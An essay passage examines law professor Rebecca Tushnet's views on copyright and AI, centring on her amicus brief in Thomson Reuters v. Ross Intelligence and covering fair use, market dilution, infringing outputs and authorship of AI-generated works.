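In September 2023, the Authors Guild sued OpenAI on behalf of dozens of best-selling writers, including Jonathan Franzen and George R.R. Martin. That week Tushnet told the Harvard Gazette that the law was not clearly on the writers' side. Courts had often found large-scale copying for data mining to be fair use, and she said Google, image search and Google Books wouldn't exist otherwise. She thought OpenAI had the better argument on training. Outputs were less certain, because a chatbot could produce something that infringed, and courts would have to decide whether to blame the company or the user.

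She held much the same view in March 2026, with more conditions. In Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*, she said that some training resembles Google Books, but that training a model that produced infringing copies every time would clearly not be fair use. She made her most detailed argument between the two interviews, in an amicus brief in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about an AI system that does not generate text.

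### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to look up court decisions. Nobody can own the decisions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law, and link each one to the passage it summarizes. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a rival search engine that would take questions in ordinary English. Ross asked to license Westlaw's material, and Thomson Reuters refused.

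Ross had about ten million court opinions but needed examples of which passages answer which questions. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the drafters labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes because this was easy, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. The finished product showed users only the judges' own words and was not generative.

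Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, at first left fair use to a jury, then changed his mind. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. It was the first US decision on fair use and AI training. Ross won on the second and third factors, but Bibas gave more weight to its commercial purpose and its plan to compete with Westlaw. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained that he considered harm to both the existing market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data.

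Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the court where Tushnet had clerked for Becker. Tushnet filed her brief on September 30, 2025, as attorney for five copyright professors, including herself. She named the other four in her blog post *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (2025) as Edward Lee, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman. The five certified that nobody else had paid for the brief, which matters because Tushnet also works for Alphabet on amicus briefs.

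The professors' main argument in *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (Tushnet, 2025) concerned the first factor, the purpose of the use. They wrote that Ross did not want the headnotes for their wording, and that its system learned patterns connecting questions to passages, did not store the headnotes, and answered with quotations that anyone may copy. They called this a "nonexpressive use" and cited cases in which courts had allowed companies to copy books to make them searchable, student papers to detect plagiarism, and game software to make compatible games. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas had set the software cases aside because code is functional and because those companies had needed to copy to innovate. The professors replied that books and term papers aren't code, and that fair use doesn't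 require strict necessity.

They also thought Bibas had misread *Warhol*. He had asked whether the two companies were in the same business, when he should have asked whether Ross's product replaced the expression in the headnotes. If competing with the copyright owner were enough to defeat fair use, 2 Live Crew would have lost in *Campbell*, because it and Acuff-Rose both sold music.

On the second factor, the professors agreed with Bibas that headnotes are not very creative, but argued that he should have given this more weight. Bibas had compared an editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut from a block of marble. They answered that a sculptor has far more choices than someone who must summarize a judge's opinion accurately, often in the judge's own words. On the third factor, they said 2,243 headnotes were a tiny part of the Westlaw database. But Thomson Reuters had complained about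 21,787 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported, and Bibas left the others for trial, so using the smaller number favors Ross.

On the fourth factor, they argued that the relevant market was for headnotes, not for Westlaw as a whole. Ross never showed its users a headnote, so nobody could use Ross to get headnotes without paying for them.

Fifteen other professors, including Sandra Aistars and Robert Brauneis, supported Thomson Reuters in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (2025). On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case," in which Ross used original material for a highly similar purpose and hoped to become a direct competitor. She called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best," according to TechSpot (2026), because training was only a step towards a rival research service.

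The facts of *Ross* were bad for Tushnet's argument. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Unlike a parodist, Ross did not need to borrow from this particular source. It could have paid lawyers to write questions directly from the opinions. The professors were right that a pattern is not protected expression. But Ross's system was learning which passage best answers a question, and Westlaw's editors had already made many of those matches. Judges understandably thought Ross was taking the value of the editors' work, even if copyright covers only part of that value.

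Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had asked the wrong question "at every turn" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses Rehearing*), and Ross's lawyers now plan to go to the Supreme Court.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for generative AI. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view. However, the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot trained on millions of books doesn't compete with any one of them as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. But it can produce infringing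 text, which Ross's search engine couldn't, and novels are much closer to the core of copyright than headnotes are.

### The Google Books comparison

Google scanned millions of books so that people could search inside them. Users saw only snippets, and another tool let them track how often a word appeared in different periods. Leval wrote the 2015 appeals court opinion that found this was fair use. Tushnet thinks some AI training works the same way, because analyzing hundreds of thousands of works can produce something useful that has little to do with the point of any one of them.

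Two federal judges in California agreed in June 2025 that training a language model is highly transformative. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup wrote that the technology was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes." In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria reached a similar conclusion about Meta's Llama models. Tushnet and her colleagues relied on both decisions in the *Ross* appeal. Alsup had distinguished *Ross* because its AI did not write new content. They replied that he had left out more important facts, including that Ross's answers came entirely from court opinions that nobody owns.

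*Bartz* was only a partial win for Anthropic. Alsup also ruled that fair use did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Calling it that is misleading, because Anthropic had won on training and the settlement was over piracy.

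The lawyer Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, makes the best-known case against comparing AI training to Google Books in "Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use". She argues that developers copy books for their expression, because a model learns to write well from how authors put words together. Google Books helps readers find a book, whereas a chatbot can give them something to read instead. Tushnet answers that nobody owns style, grammar or technique, and that human writers learn them from books too.

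Both arguments have some force, but the comparison to the search cases seems weaker for generative AI than for Ross. Those cases depended on outputs that pointed to the original or reported facts about it. Courts can still find training transformative, as Alsup and Chhabria did, but they have to extend the search cases. According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, Thomson Reuters's lawyers accepted that such copying may be fair in some circumstances, but not when the aim is a commercial substitute.

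### Competition and lost license fees

Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he gave authors their most promising argument, now called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce huge numbers of new ones in a fraction of the time a person takes to write one. Even if none of them copies a sentence, together they could crowd out human authors. Chhabria thought this would often make training unlawful. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered almost no evidence that this was happening to them.

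Tushnet rejects the theory. She told Harvard Magazine that copyright has never treated competition from non-infringing works as harm, and that such competition is good because it gives audiences more choice. Record players put restaurant musicians out of work, but that wasn't unfair to the musicians. If someone learns from Google Books when Franklin Roosevelt was born and so doesn't buy the book, the author loses a sale, but the reader has only taken a fact, which nobody owns.

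The record player is a less helpful example than it looks. Restaurant musicians got no help, but Congress decided in 1909 that record companies had to pay songwriters because the records used their songs. Authors whose books trained a model can argue that they are in the songwriters' position. The statute also helps them, because it requires courts to consider how the use affects the market for the work and contains no requirement that the effect come from a similar copy.

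Tushnet's reading still fits the older cases better. In the Google Books opinion, Leval looked for harm to the protected part of a book, and if any competition counted, a publisher could object when a novelist learned the trade from its books. But those cases did not involve a machine that can write a competing novel in minutes. *Ross* also makes her position harder to defend, because the Third Circuit held Ross's competition with Westlaw against it even though Ross's outputs infringed nothing. The debate continues, and the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion: Competition Is Not Infringement* (December 2026) argues against the market dilution theory.

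Authors also claim a more direct loss, the fee a developer would have paid for a license to train. Tushnet replies with the circularity problem from her earlier work. She told Harvard Magazine that recognizing a "training market" would threaten existing fair uses and inventions nobody has thought of yet. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count these fees. Bibas counted a potential training market, and Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) defended that decision.

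The best reply to Tushnet is that this market now exists. News publishers have sold licenses to AI companies, and in 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training license. Thomson Reuters trained its own search tool on its headnotes. These facts make the case look more like *Texaco*, in which the court counted fees that similar companies were already paying. But some developers may be paying to avoid a lawsuit or to get cleaner files, and such payments don't prove that they needed permission.

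Mills reports that the Third Circuit found training unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That would be a much broader rule than the one in the introduction to Montgomery-Reeves's opinion, which mentions direct competition and a similar purpose but not licensing.

### Infringing outputs and copies inside the model

Tushnet has always treated outputs separately from training. In 2023 she compared a chatbot to a computer, which people can use or misuse, and said the law should concentrate on the misuse. By 2026 she had a more precise test for models that sometimes produce infringing copies. If innocent prompts readily produce copies, the training is probably to blame and the case for fair use is weaker, but if a user has to work hard to extract one, blaming the model is probably wrong. She said two district courts had ruled this way in 2025.

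She presumably meant *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but neither case was a strong test of the idea. The writers who sued in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies, and the experts in *Kadrey* could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Disney's lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney is a better test because the studio says simple requests produce recognizable pictures of its characters.

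The comparison with a computer also has limits. A company that runs a chatbot produces every output on its own servers and can block many of the bad ones, while a company that sells a computer has no control over what the buyer does next. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of the chatbot company, even when a user is trying to get a copy.

The dispute between *The New York Times* and OpenAI partly concerns this point. The newspaper showed ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles, and OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get them. The Justice Department has since backed OpenAI on fair use. In September 2026, Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that he agreed with the department's legal analysis but that readers were right to be skeptical of its motives.

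Some copyright owners go further and argue that the model itself is an illegal copy. Tushnet said she knew of no evidence that models contain copies of most of the works they learned from. A few books are exceptions, including the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*, which some models can largely reproduce. She thinks courts will probably treat a model as containing a copy of a work if it will easily give a user a decent one.

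Tushnet considers whether a model is itself a copy less important than it seems, because everyone agrees that developers make copies during training and need fair use or another excuse for doing so. That is true of whether a developer is liable at all, but less true of the consequences. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a developer whose model counts as one could lose the model, and anyone who passed it on could also be liable.

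### Why she would use other laws

Tushnet said in the 2026 interview that she was in "an odd position," because she doesn't think most generative AI is good for society and doesn't think copyright is the right way to regulate it. She did not fully explain the harm there, but in 2023 she had mentioned lies, hallucinations, defamation, bad advice about poisonous mushrooms and lost jobs. Her point was that copyright owners want to be paid, and paying them would not solve any of these problems.

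She would apply defamation law to defamatory statements, whether a person or a machine wrote them, and address lost jobs through labor and unfair competition law. She also warned against writing new rules too early. Thomas Edison expected businessmen to use the phonograph to record memos, and a law based on that guess would not have accounted for the music industry.

Labor law has already helped some writers. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America ended its strike with a contract that limited how studios could use AI. But most novelists and illustrators are freelancers, who generally have no right to bargain collectively, and federal copyright law overrides many state claims that amount to complaints about copying. They may have to wait for Congress to act before labor law or unfair competition law can help them, while copyright is already available to them, even if it is an awkward tool for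 protecting their income.

Tushnet doubts that rejecting fair use would protect authors for long. She expects it would mostly move money from AI companies to Thomson Reuters, Warner and other large copyright owners. Authors might get one payment for existing books, but publishers would write AI rights into future contracts and pay nothing extra, or pay tiny sums like the ones musicians complain about getting from Spotify. She draws on the writers Cory Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin, who argue that artists lack market power rather than rights.

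This is a prediction, and the early evidence is mixed. The *Bartz* settlement provided about $3,000 per book before legal fees, a significant sum for many authors, but also the kind of single payment she described. HarperCollins let authors decide whether to accept its AI offer, so at least one large publisher did not keep the right for itself. A new writer with no bargaining power may not get that choice. Even if Tushnet is right about the money, her argument offers less to authors who want to be able to refuse, and she knows that many fan writers never sought payment.

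### Who owns AI output

Tushnet agrees with the Copyright Office that a work produced with AI needs a human author to be copyrighted. She told the Harvard Gazette that she can't own a forest but can own what she contributes to a good photograph of one. In the same way, someone who reworks an AI image enough to make it express their own ideas can own those changes.

The strongest objection comes from people who put a lot of work into their prompts. Jason Allen said he tried at least 624 prompts to make an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, but the Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts the AI had made. A photographer can get a copyright by pressing a button. The usual answer is that the photographer decides what will be in the picture, while someone who writes a prompt asks for a result and sees what comes back. But many photographs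 depend on luck, and courts seldom ask how much the photographer controlled.

Tushnet has acknowledged that the law is unclear here. According to Harvard Law Today's *Copyright law 'struggling' to parse AI's ascendancy* (2026), she thinks nearly 250 years of putting off hard decisions about machine-assisted works have made the AI cases harder. Courts could be generous to photographers without saying exactly how much a person must contribute, because there was always someone behind the camera.

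Copyright's requirement of a human author also gives film studios a reason to keep hiring writers, since anyone could copy a script that no person had written. This is a small exception to her view that copyright won't help with lost jobs.
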